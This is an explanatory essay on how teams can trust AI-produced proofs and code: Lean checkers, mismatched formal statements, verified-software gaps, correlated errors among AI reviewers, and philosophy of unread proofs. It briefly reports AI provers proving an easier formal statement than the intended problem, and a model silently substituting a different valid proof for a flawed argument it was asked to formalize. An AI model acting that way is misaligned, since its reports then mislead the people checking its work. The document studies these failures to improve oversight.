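Joachim Breitner wanted a checker whose approval would be reliable even if it had bugs nobody had thought of yet. In January 2026, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* reported that Lean's logic could be interpreted in set theory, but that nobody had yet formally proved that every Lean theorem is true under that interpretation. It was therefore possible, though unlikely, that the logic itself contained a contradiction, in which case even a kernel with no programming errors could accept a false theorem.

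The interpretation assigns a set to every expression in Lean. Any proof of a statement must be a member of that statement's set, and the set for a contradiction is empty. If every step that a checker accepts respects this interpretation, the checker can never accept a proof of a contradiction, because the proof would have to be a member of the empty set.

From 30 July, Breitner worked with Claude on a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. It checked a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. His later checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. It checked all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in the export of Alpöge's proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

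This guarantee assumes that the axioms of set theory are consistent. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, a type of extremely large infinite set. Mathematicians can't prove that consistency from the standard axioms, but a contradiction there would undermine far more than one theorem about prime numbers.

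The guarantee also doesn't cover everything that happens when con-leche runs. Con-leche is a Lean program, so it depends on a compiler, the runtime (the software that supports a program while it runs) and the computer. One of the August bugs was in that runtime. And if con-leche's correctness proof depends on Lean's kernel, a kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through.

For Alpöge's proof to be wrong, though, con-leche, nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel would all have to miss the error. The last three have no formal guarantee, but most of the faults that could affect con-leche wouldn't affect nanoda, which doesn't use Lean's runtime. An invalid step is therefore very unlikely, and a team that receives such a proof would do better to spend its time checking the theorem's statement.

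### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, because subtraction has to return a natural number and none is below zero. This makes some familiar rules false. For example, (m − n) + n normally equals m, but in Lean it equals 3 when m = 2 and n = 3.

Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 0 − 1 is 0, which makes some absurd statements true. Someone might ask an AI system to prove that some number stays the same when you subtract 1 from it. No integer has this property, but 0 does in Lean's natural numbers. The proof takes one line, and every kernel will correctly accept it.

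An AI system that searches for any proof Lean will accept may well use such an opening without intending to cheat. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124, which concerns sums of powers of whole numbers. The proof was valid, but the formal statement followed a published wording of the problem that was much easier than the question Paul Erdős and his co-authors had posed in another paper.

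The Riemann Hypothesis was a favourable case in this respect. In the discussion that Rute opened, Timothy Chow contrasted a well-known conjecture with a lemma in a preprint. Experts can agree on a formal statement of the conjecture once, in advance, and everyone can use it. For the lemma, an average referee has to check alone whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper, which Chow considers very hard even when the author cooperates.

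### Valid proofs of a different argument

Sometimes the theorem is right but Lean has checked a different proof from the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that claimed the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression is 1, but this factorisation gives −1.

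When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model instead produced a correct proof with the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. A user who saw only that Lean accepted the proof would wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The paper is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* concluded that nobody now needed to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics.

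Relying on a machine-checked proof that nobody can read is reasonable for the final theorem, provided that its formal statement is right, but not for the rest of the paper. One lemma solves an equation and bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of the function it starts from. Bastounis and colleagues found that the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. The Lean theorem assumes more to reach the same conclusion, so it doesn't establish the paper's lemma.

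The difference arises because the two proofs sum different infinite series. The terms in the paper's series shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, while those in the Lean proof shrink like the inverse fourth power, which requires one more derivative. A later estimate involving pressure also differs in both its bound and its method of proof.

Both versions of the lemma may be true, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper's is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with four derivatives has no machine-checked proof of it, even though the paper came with a large Lean library that appears to cover it.

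They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem, so none can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. This worst-case result doesn't rule out useful checks of a particular paper. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the lemma with the Lean code, it found the difference between four and five derivatives in under three and a half minutes.

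Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof, so his readers only have to match one short statement. But the certification doesn't cover the explanation in his note, and any readable version people write later will need its own check, by a referee or by comparing it with the code.

### What a verified program guarantees

Programmers can use Lean in the same way to prove that a program meets its specification, but the proof doesn't show that the specification is right. If a programmer specifies that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, Lean will accept a proof that a function implementing that rule meets the specification, even though the function wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year.

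When the program is in another language, somebody first has to translate it. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe how their company does this for cryptographic code that is in real use:

1. A translation tool turns the Rust code into Lean.
2. Libraries of formal definitions supply the specification, which says what the cryptography should do.
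3. AI systems, including Aristotle, write proofs that the translated code meets the specification.
4. Lean's kernel checks every proof.

Klaus and colleagues say that the AI systems can't compromise soundness, because of the last step. This is true of the proofs, but the kernel doesn't check whether the tool translated the Rust code faithfully or whether the library definitions are right. Users also have to trust the Rust compiler, because they run the compiled Rust code and not the Lean translation.

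A well-known example shows what can go wrong outside the proof. Early in 2026 a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean and proved the new version correct. In the talk *Lean*, De Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, presented the result with the words "Not tested. Proved." and said that it held for every possible input.

In April, Gopinathan looked for bugs in the program and found two. The user bumbledraven (2026) posted the resulting article to Hacker News as *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*. One bug was in a part of the program's behaviour that nobody had specified, and it allowed a denial-of-service attack, which makes a program unavailable to its users. The other was a heap overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory reserved for it. It was in Lean's C++ runtime, which every compiled Lean program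 depends on.

One reader on the forum objected that the title was unfair, since Gopinathan had found no error in the code that the proofs covered. The objection is correct, and a determined search that found nothing wrong in that code is good evidence for the proofs. But people who install a compression library want to know whether a hostile file can crash their server. They can't learn that from a theorem about the program's output unless someone has also specified how much time and memory the program may use and how it must respond to damaged input.

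The proofs would not have made either bug harder to find by ordinary testing. A team with a verified program can therefore spend less effort testing the verified part and more testing the places where it interacts with other software, but stopping altogether would be a mistake.

### What people must still be able to read

To find out which theorem Alpöge's 17 million lines prove, a person only has to read the statement and then the definitions it uses, until they reach ones they trust other people to have checked. For the Riemann Hypothesis, that means reading one line of Lean, the definition of the zeta function and some standard material about complex numbers.

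The reader has to notice how a small change would alter the statement's meaning. If someone replaced `s.re = 1 / 2` with `s.re < 1`, the line would still be about the zeros of the zeta function, but it would state a result that mathematicians proved in 1896. A reader needs to know some number theory to notice this, and some Lean to notice that `1 / 2` could mean 0, so someone who knows only one of the two might miss a serious error. A team could plant changes of both kinds in correct statements and measure how many its members find.

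People must also be able to read the results of the checks. They need to know that a file can compile with a proof missing, that the list of axioms will show this, and that a checker that declines a proof hasn't found a mistake in it. They should also check that the file they received is the one the checkers accepted. Sutherland published a digital fingerprint of each file so that others could confirm this. These skills are much easier to learn than the mathematics, and they are the same for every proof.

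Readers of a paper with a Lean version need to compare the main theorem and each lemma they intend to reuse with their formal counterparts. For a program, they need to read the specification, work out what it doesn't cover, and identify which translation tools, compilers and runtimes they are trusting.

Some formal statements are themselves too difficult for most teams to understand. A team without a specialist in von Neumann algebras could run every available checker on OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture and still not be able to tell whether the theorem they checked is the one OpenAI announced.

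## What can a team do when nobody can check the work and there is no formal proof?

A team that can't follow an AI system's method can sometimes still check the answer. If that isn't possible, the team can ask another AI system or an outside expert. It can also change its plans so that less depends on the answer being right.

### Checking an answer without understanding the method

Suppose an AI system writes a fast program for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and nobody on the team can follow it. Given matrices A and B, the program says that their product is C. The team could multiply A by B in the ordinary way and compare, but then it would gain nothing from the fast program. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a quicker test:

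1. Choose a column r of random 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If A(Br) and Cr differ, C is wrong. If they are the same, repeat with a new r.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the program's answer, C, has 51 in place of 50. If r is (0, 1), then A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the check detects the error. If r is (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and the check misses it. The check detects the error only when the second entry of r is 1, which is true of two of the four possible columns of 0s and 1s.

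For matrices of any size, a wrong product passes one round with probability at most 1/2. If an entry in C is wrong, switching the random number that multiplies it from 0 to 1, with the other random numbers fixed, changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr in that row. The difference can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values. The chance that a wrong product passes all 20 of 20 rounds is at most 1 in 1,048,576.

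Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Twenty rounds of the test take at most 60 million, so the team can test every product as the program runs. The team must use exact arithmetic, because rounding can make correct results differ slightly. It must also choose r after the program returns C, since a program with access to r beforehand could produce a wrong C that passes.

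A similar test works for formulas. The faulty factorisation that Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)², is true only when x is 1 or −1. Someone who tried a random whole number from 1 to a million would have a one-in-a-million chance of missing the mistake. In general, if neither side contains a power of x higher than d, a false identity can hold for at most d values of x.

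Random checks are this powerful only when there is a mathematical limit on how often a wrong answer can pass them. No such limit applies to the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, which holds for every whole number n from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40.

### Testing code that nobody has read

Most programs have no such limit, but a team can still test them against a rule. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that every correct output satisfies, and a tool runs the program on thousands of random inputs to check it. For a compression program, the rule might be that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original file, which the team can test without knowing how the compression works.

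The rule may be too weak to catch a bad program. A program that leaves every file unchanged obeys the compression rule, so the team also needs a rule about size. A team also can't write rules about things it doesn't know, such as the fact that most century years aren't leap years.

Random inputs can also miss rare cases. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe a program that used the wrong variable in one calculation. It passed 200 random tests, then failed 1,297 of a million. A fault this rare gets through 200 tests about 77% of the time.

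If a program passes n random tests, a team can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in n such inputs. So 10,000 clean tests suggest a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, provided that real inputs resemble the random ones. This may be enough for a photo editor, but not for an aircraft. To show by testing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, a team would need to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, or over 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical testing can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

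Back-to-back testing, also called differential testing, needs no rule. The team could run an old version and its replacement on the same inputs and compare the outputs. A slow, simple program that the team understands is also good for checking a fast one that it doesn't. A difference doesn't show which program is wrong, but it gives the team a specific case to work out by hand. The larger weakness is that both programs may make the same mistake.

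### When two checkers make the same mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always miss the same faults, they both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. Adding the second reviewer then nearly halves the number of missed faults, instead of cutting it to a tenth.

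In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson measured how often separately written programs fail together. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, under instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once a program had passed its 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million more.

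Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected by chance from their individual failure rates. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. To determine whether three points lay on a straight line, some programmers checked for an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. Students from different universities made some of the same mistakes.

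Supporters of the method criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused them of misstating it. Forty years after the study, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with AI coding agents and got a similar result (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tested 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

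Many of these programs contained the same geometry error. The specification was about the smallest circle that contains three points, but the programs used the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, the second circle is far larger.

Combining programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took every possible group of three programs and accepted the majority's answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removes a mistake made by one of the three programs unless another program makes the same mistake.

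Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit with 12 models, most of them small or old. Taking the majority answer from five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When the same model wrote all five, they achieved 24% of the gain expected from independent failures. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so a team that wants a second version would do better to change the model than the prompt. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed.

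### Other AI systems as reviewers

Reviewers built on language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models were more likely to share errors, even when different companies had made them. Better AI reviewers may therefore make fewer mistakes but agree more often on the ones they do make.

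Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of AI judges is worth. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of c, the panel is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent judges. The paper's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At the same correlation, 100 judges would be worth about 2.5. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

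A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A different kind of check seems more useful than another similar judge. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports that replacing one of seven AI judges with a separate verification signal made the panel more accurate, though all the gains came on items where the vote was close.

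Two recent tests of AI code reviewers found very different detection rates. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a change was merged and 64.2% of those they found afterwards. The bugs found afterwards matter more here because they had already got past the usual checks. Reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on companies' private code than on public code. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems caught only about a third of known defects.

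The gap may be partly due to the models and the choice of bugs. Two of the three systems in *CR-Bench-v2* also couldn't run code or use other tools. The third, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by how useful its comments were would greatly overestimate how much it catches. Both tests count only bugs that somebody eventually found, so they don't measure how well AI reviewers find bugs that people always miss.

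In mathematics, how a team sets up an AI reviewer matters a lot. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares AI checkers on 21 proofs. The standard checkers repeatedly accepted invalid proofs and rejected valid ones, and rerunning them gave much the same verdicts. The paper's own stricter checker caught all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of the 11 valid ones. This is promising, but a checker that catches only 75% of invalid proofs would still catch all 10 about 6% of the time. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a grading procedure that cut wrongly accepted written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5 but also rejected more correct ones.

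These tests of proof checkers are small because experts have to grade every proof first. The one in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses only 16 proofs from First Proof's second round, 13 of them flawed. A checker that rejected every proof would be right 81% of the time.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace human reviewers if several independent agents have to agree. It accepts that a model may miss the kind of mistake it tends to make. The studies of shared errors suggest that using different models only partly solves this, so when nobody can read the code, agreement among AI reviewers is weak evidence that it is correct.

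An objection can be much more useful than an approval. If an AI reviewer says that a program fails on a certain input, anyone can run the program on that input to check. A mathematician can often check a proposed counterexample without following the proof. A team that can't judge a review should therefore ask for a case where the work fails, though the team learns little if the reviewer doesn't find one.

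### Outside experts

An outside expert may have the knowledge the team lacks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, show how much expertise a check can require. They gave AI agents the central questions of two machine learning papers that weren't yet public. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and additional computing power. The original papers' researchers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

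They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had looked for a way to detect when a model's predictions become unreliable. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agents had supplied code that reproduced their results, so a team that reran the experiments would have got the same numbers and might have believed the conclusion.

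The reviewers were experts who had already spent months on the same questions. Grading took days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. The agents' writing made the job harder. The researchers had asked for a more readable version, but one reviewer still found it "dense and heavily hedged". Few teams can find someone who knows the exact question, and a more general expert would probably need longer or notice less.

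The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. But their criticisms were specific enough for others to assess, and AI reviewers had raised many of the same ones. The AI reviewers listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. The agents' own review step never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether it would have recommended accepting a good one.

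One expert's overall opinion can also be unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in which separate committees disagreed on about a quarter of accept-or-reject decisions. Such decisions depend partly on taste. A team would do better to ask the expert a narrow question, such as whether the experiments support the main conclusion or whether a particular lemma is true. Narrow questions also take less of the expert's time.

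### Making the decision depend less on the result

If no expert is available, the team can ask the AI system for a simpler method, even if the program runs more slowly or the theorem is weaker. This is more useful than asking for clearer writing, which may not be enough, as the rewritten papers showed. The team can also ask for an answer that comes with its own check. For example, a scheduling program could output the timetable itself, which anyone can check for clashes, instead of only reporting that one exists.

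Another option is to use the result only where the team can undo the effects. It could run a new program alongside the old one for a month and compare their outputs, while acting only on the old one's. Running two programs can also make a system safer if it switches to a safe state when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe how two programs controlled the Airbus A310's flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if they differed by too much, because the crew could land safely without it. On a Swedish railway, signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

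A company can restore an old version of its software in minutes, but that doesn't undo every effect of the new one, such as a leak of customers' data. A mathematician can limit the damage from a doubtful lemma by stating a theorem as conditional on it, so that readers know what to discard if the lemma is false.

The team can also wait. Suppose nobody can check a company's AI-written program for paying suppliers. The program would save $10,000 a month, but the company thinks there is a 5% chance of a serious fault, which would leave it $2 million worse off over the first year. An outside review would take two months, cost $15,000 and catch 80% of serious faults. The table compares the expected results over that year.

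| | Use it now | Wait for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Savings if the program is sound | 95% × $120,000 = $114,000 | 95% × $100,000 = $95,000 |
| Loss from a serious fault | 5% × $2 million = $100,000 | 1% × $2 million = $20,000 |
| Cost of the review | $0 | $15,000 |
| Expected result | $14,000 gain | $60,000 gain |

Waiting is better by tens of thousands of dollars, even if the reviewer also wrongly rejects one sound program in ten. The company should use the program at once only if it thinks the chance of a serious fault is below about 2.2%, and it may have little basis for that estimate.

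Being able to undo mistakes can make using the program now better than waiting. Suppose the company's bank holds each payment for a day so that staff can cancel wrong ones, which limits the loss to $200,000. Using the program now then has an expected gain of $104,000, compared with $78,000 for waiting.

Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to learn something. If the company waited two months without a review, it would lose the savings and learn nothing. A mathematician who holds back a proof gains little unless someone studies it or tests its consequences.

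### When the component is already in use

A team may already depend on a program when it discovers that nobody can check the code, perhaps because the one person who understood it has left. The steps below start by limiting the damage and leave the slowest checks until later.

1. List what the program can do and who relies on it. A program that drafts reports is less urgent than one that sends money or deletes records.
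2. Stop it from doing anything that the team can't undo, or have a person approve each such action. If neither is possible and a fault could do serious harm, switch the program off or go back to an older version.
3. Stop changing it. Keep a copy of the exact version in use, with its inputs and outputs, so that everyone checks the same thing.
4. Write down rules that its outputs must obey, and test them on both past records and new inputs. For a payment program, one rule is that the payments add up to the approved invoices.
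5. Compare it with something that works differently, such as the old version or a slow program that the team can read. Work out by hand a few of the cases where they disagree.
6. Ask AI reviewers from different companies for inputs that make it fail, and run those inputs. Plant some known faults in a separate copy to see how many the reviewers find.
7. Give the remaining questions to an outside expert, starting with the part that could do the most harm.
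8. Set a date for deciding whether to keep the program, keep it with limits or replace it with one that somebody on the team can understand.

If any of these steps reveals a fault, the team also has to look for past results it affected and tell the people who used them. The saved inputs and outputs make this much easier. Without the date in the last step, a temporary limit could easily stay in place for years while the people who know why it exists leave.

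## Does a team know a result that none of its members understands?

A team can't always replace a result that nobody understands. By late November 2026, several independent programs had accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but nobody understood all of it, not even the man who announced it. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether anyone knows the result in cases like this. On most of the views below, a team can know the result if it has good evidence that the check is reliable and at least one member understands the statement. The team still won't know why the result is true, so it will find the result harder to extend, repair and teach.

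### Knowing through other people

In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If knowing something requires having the evidence yourself, then nobody knew the paper's conclusion. Hardwig finds that hard to accept and offers two alternatives. Either a person can know something through evidence that only other people have, or the group as a whole knows the conclusion.

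Suppose a proof combines algebra, analysis and a long calculation, and three members of a team each check one part. None of them can justify the theorem alone, but together they have checked the whole proof. If each has good reason to trust the other two, it seems natural to say that the team knows the theorem.

Nobody has checked any part of the argument in an unread AI proof. People instead share the evidence that a valid proof exists. For the Riemann Hypothesis, number theorists could vouch for the definition of the zeta function, Lean's developers for the checkers, and Sutherland and others for the runs. Few people could have judged all of this alone, so Hardwig's argument fits the case quite well. It doesn't support a team that has only an AI system's assurance, because then nobody has the evidence.

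### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer took over 1,000 hours to check.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that anyone who accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had changed the meaning of "proof". Proofs had always been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through every step, and nobody could do that with the computer's part. Tymoczko concluded that belief in the theorem rested partly on the experiment of running a computer.

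Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with one genius, Simon. At first the others could follow Simon's proofs. Later they couldn't, but they accepted his results anyway because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought people had better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but he saw both as appeals to authority.

The comparison fits an AI system's unsupported claim better than it fits the Riemann proof. Simon left nothing for anyone else to test. Appel and Haken's readers could rerun a program, but they had to trust code written for that one problem. Lean's checkers are general programs that people have tried on many other proofs, and anyone can give the same exported file to a different checker. (Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in another proof assistant in 2005.) Tymoczko is still right that the evidence includes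 an experiment, although the experiment is now much better.

Surveying a proof doesn't give certainty either. If a reader has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of misjudging each step, they have only about a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a mistake. Referees spent years checking Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all of it. Hales's team finished a formal proof in 2014.

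Tyler Burge answered the claim about experiments in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). When a colleague tells you a theorem, hearing it only gives you access to what your colleague knows, and isn't experimental evidence about numbers. Burge holds that people are entitled to believe a message they understand unless they have reason to doubt it, and that much the same can be true of a computer's output.

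Both of his conditions matter to a team. The kernel bugs of 2026 give some reason to doubt any single checker, so the team needs positive evidence, such as agreement between checkers that work differently. That evidence comes from experience, so in practice the team's position moves back towards Tymoczko's. The other condition is that the team understands the message. A team that doesn't know what a von Neumann algebra is can know that Lean accepted a file about Connes's conjecture, but it has a much weaker claim to know the theorem.

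### Proof as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because people read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it elsewhere. They thought nobody would do this for a formal proof that a program is correct, so such a proof would never earn the same trust. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED".

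Kallel and El Louadi note that people often treat the success of proof assistants as a refutation of this argument, and it is at least a partial one. Thousands of people use the same few kernels, and some of them write rival kernels or try to break the existing ones. A kernel therefore gets the kind of scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought a verification would never get, and every proof it checks benefits. The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis had similar scrutiny, so only the proof itself had none.

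In "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer also criticised program verification, because a proof is about abstract objects, while a running program is an event in a physical machine. We can prove that an algorithm sorts every list, but not that a particular computer will do so, because its memory might be faulty. Fetzer didn't think the problem was social. A community can accept a bad proof or ignore a good one, so acceptance doesn't make a proof valid.

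Fetzer's point applies strongly to software. The verified compression program had a bug in the runtime underneath it, the kind of gap he described. The Riemann Hypothesis isn't about any machine, so his objection applies only to the claim that the checkers ran properly. Dozens of people got the same result on different computers, so a hardware fault is very unlikely to explain it.

Kallel and El Louadi extend Fetzer's argument to the statements of theorems. Suppose you want a program to confirm that a formal statement S captures an informal question Q. The program can compare only formal statements, so you first have to write Q formally, as S′, and then you have to ask whether S′ captures Q. However many times you repeat this, a person eventually has to judge whether the symbols mean what the question meant. So however good the checkers become, a team will need at least one person, inside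 or outside it, who can make that judgment.

### The same argument in 2026

DeMillo and Lipton returned to the subject after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they argue that a proof people can't read "fails to function as a proof at all", for three reasons they call specification, regress and utility.

A formal proof is only as good as its definitions. Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces says that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Euler hadn't thought to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians took about a century to settle on the right definition. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to produce flawless proofs based on badly chosen definitions.

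This has already happened, for example with the easier version of Erdős problem 124. But they also predict that for truly interesting theorems, people will keep revising the definitions and "formal provers will always report *FAILED*". The Riemann Hypothesis is a counterexample, because its definition was ready before the proof existed and the checkers accepted the proof.

Their second reason is that somebody has to check the checker. They cite Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a back door that appears in nobody's source code. They say a reader has to trust the AI system's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. The AI system's reasoning doesn't belong on that list, because whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on how the AI system came up with it. Hindustan Times responds similarly to the objection that one computer is marking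 another's homework. An AI model is statistical, while a proof checker follows fixed rules, so there is little reason to expect them to make the same mistakes.

Kumar got the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture past nanoda through a bug separate from the one in the other checker, although DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's failure to blind spots that the two checkers shared. A third checker with neither bug would have rejected the proof. However many checkers a team adds, the last one goes unchecked, as human referees do, so the team can only make an undetected error less likely.

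They are more persuasive when they warn that a single false lemma in a shared library would make any statement provable. The checks on the Riemann proof reduced this danger by covering every definition and theorem the proof uses, including those from Mathlib. A team that checks only its own new files doesn't get the same protection.

Their last reason is that even a valid proof is of little use if nobody can read it. People learn only whether it was verified, and they get no technique to reuse.

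Knowing only that a result is true can be very useful. Hindustan Times reports that large parts of number theory depend on the generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge's code also proves. For example, one way to check whether a number n is prime is to run a short test on it with many starting values. In 1990 Eric Bach proved that if the generalised hypothesis holds, every composite n fails for some starting value up to 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 100-digit number that is at most about 106,000 values. Now that the hypothesis is proved, a programmer can rely on the test without understanding the proof. Other guaranteed tests already existed, so this changes little in practice, but every other theorem that assumed the generalised hypothesis now holds without that assumption too.

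DeMillo and Lipton suggest that an AI company should submit a result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain it and answer questions from the floor. This would be a good test of whether anybody understands the result but a poor test of whether it is true, because an author can also explain a false lemma, as Voevodsky probably could have.

### Must a proof be intelligible?

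In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something mathematicians can share and understand. They accept that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians often trust each other's results. But they think a proof is special because a person can in principle check it without trusting anyone, and so have a reason other than testimony to believe the theorem.

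Someone who reruns a checker on their own computer has to trust the checker, but not Alpöge or Anthropic. De Toffoli and Duede are right that this is different from following an argument, but that doesn't mean the person doesn't know the theorem. Most mathematicians who use Fermat's Last Theorem haven't worked through its proof, and few people would deny that those mathematicians know it is true.

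Human mathematics also has results that probably no single person understands in full. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, takes up more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles by about 100 people. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one part had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004, in over 1,200 pages. By the strictest reading of De Toffoli and Duede's standard, nobody can check the whole proof alone.

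Somebody once understood each part of the classification, though, and a reader who got stuck could ask them. When Alpöge published his proof, nobody could answer questions about large parts of it.

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, compares proofs with programs. People readily call a chess-playing neural network a program, although nobody can explain from its numbers why it chose a move. The comparison shows that people can come to accept and use things they don't understand. But someone who wants to win at chess needs only the move, whereas mathematicians usually want the reason as well.

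### Knowing that a result is true and understanding why

A person who understands a proof can say which ideas make the theorem true and what would go wrong if an assumption changed. A checker's verdict doesn't help with either. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes what Kevin Buzzard said about the Riemann Hypothesis a few days after the announcement: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

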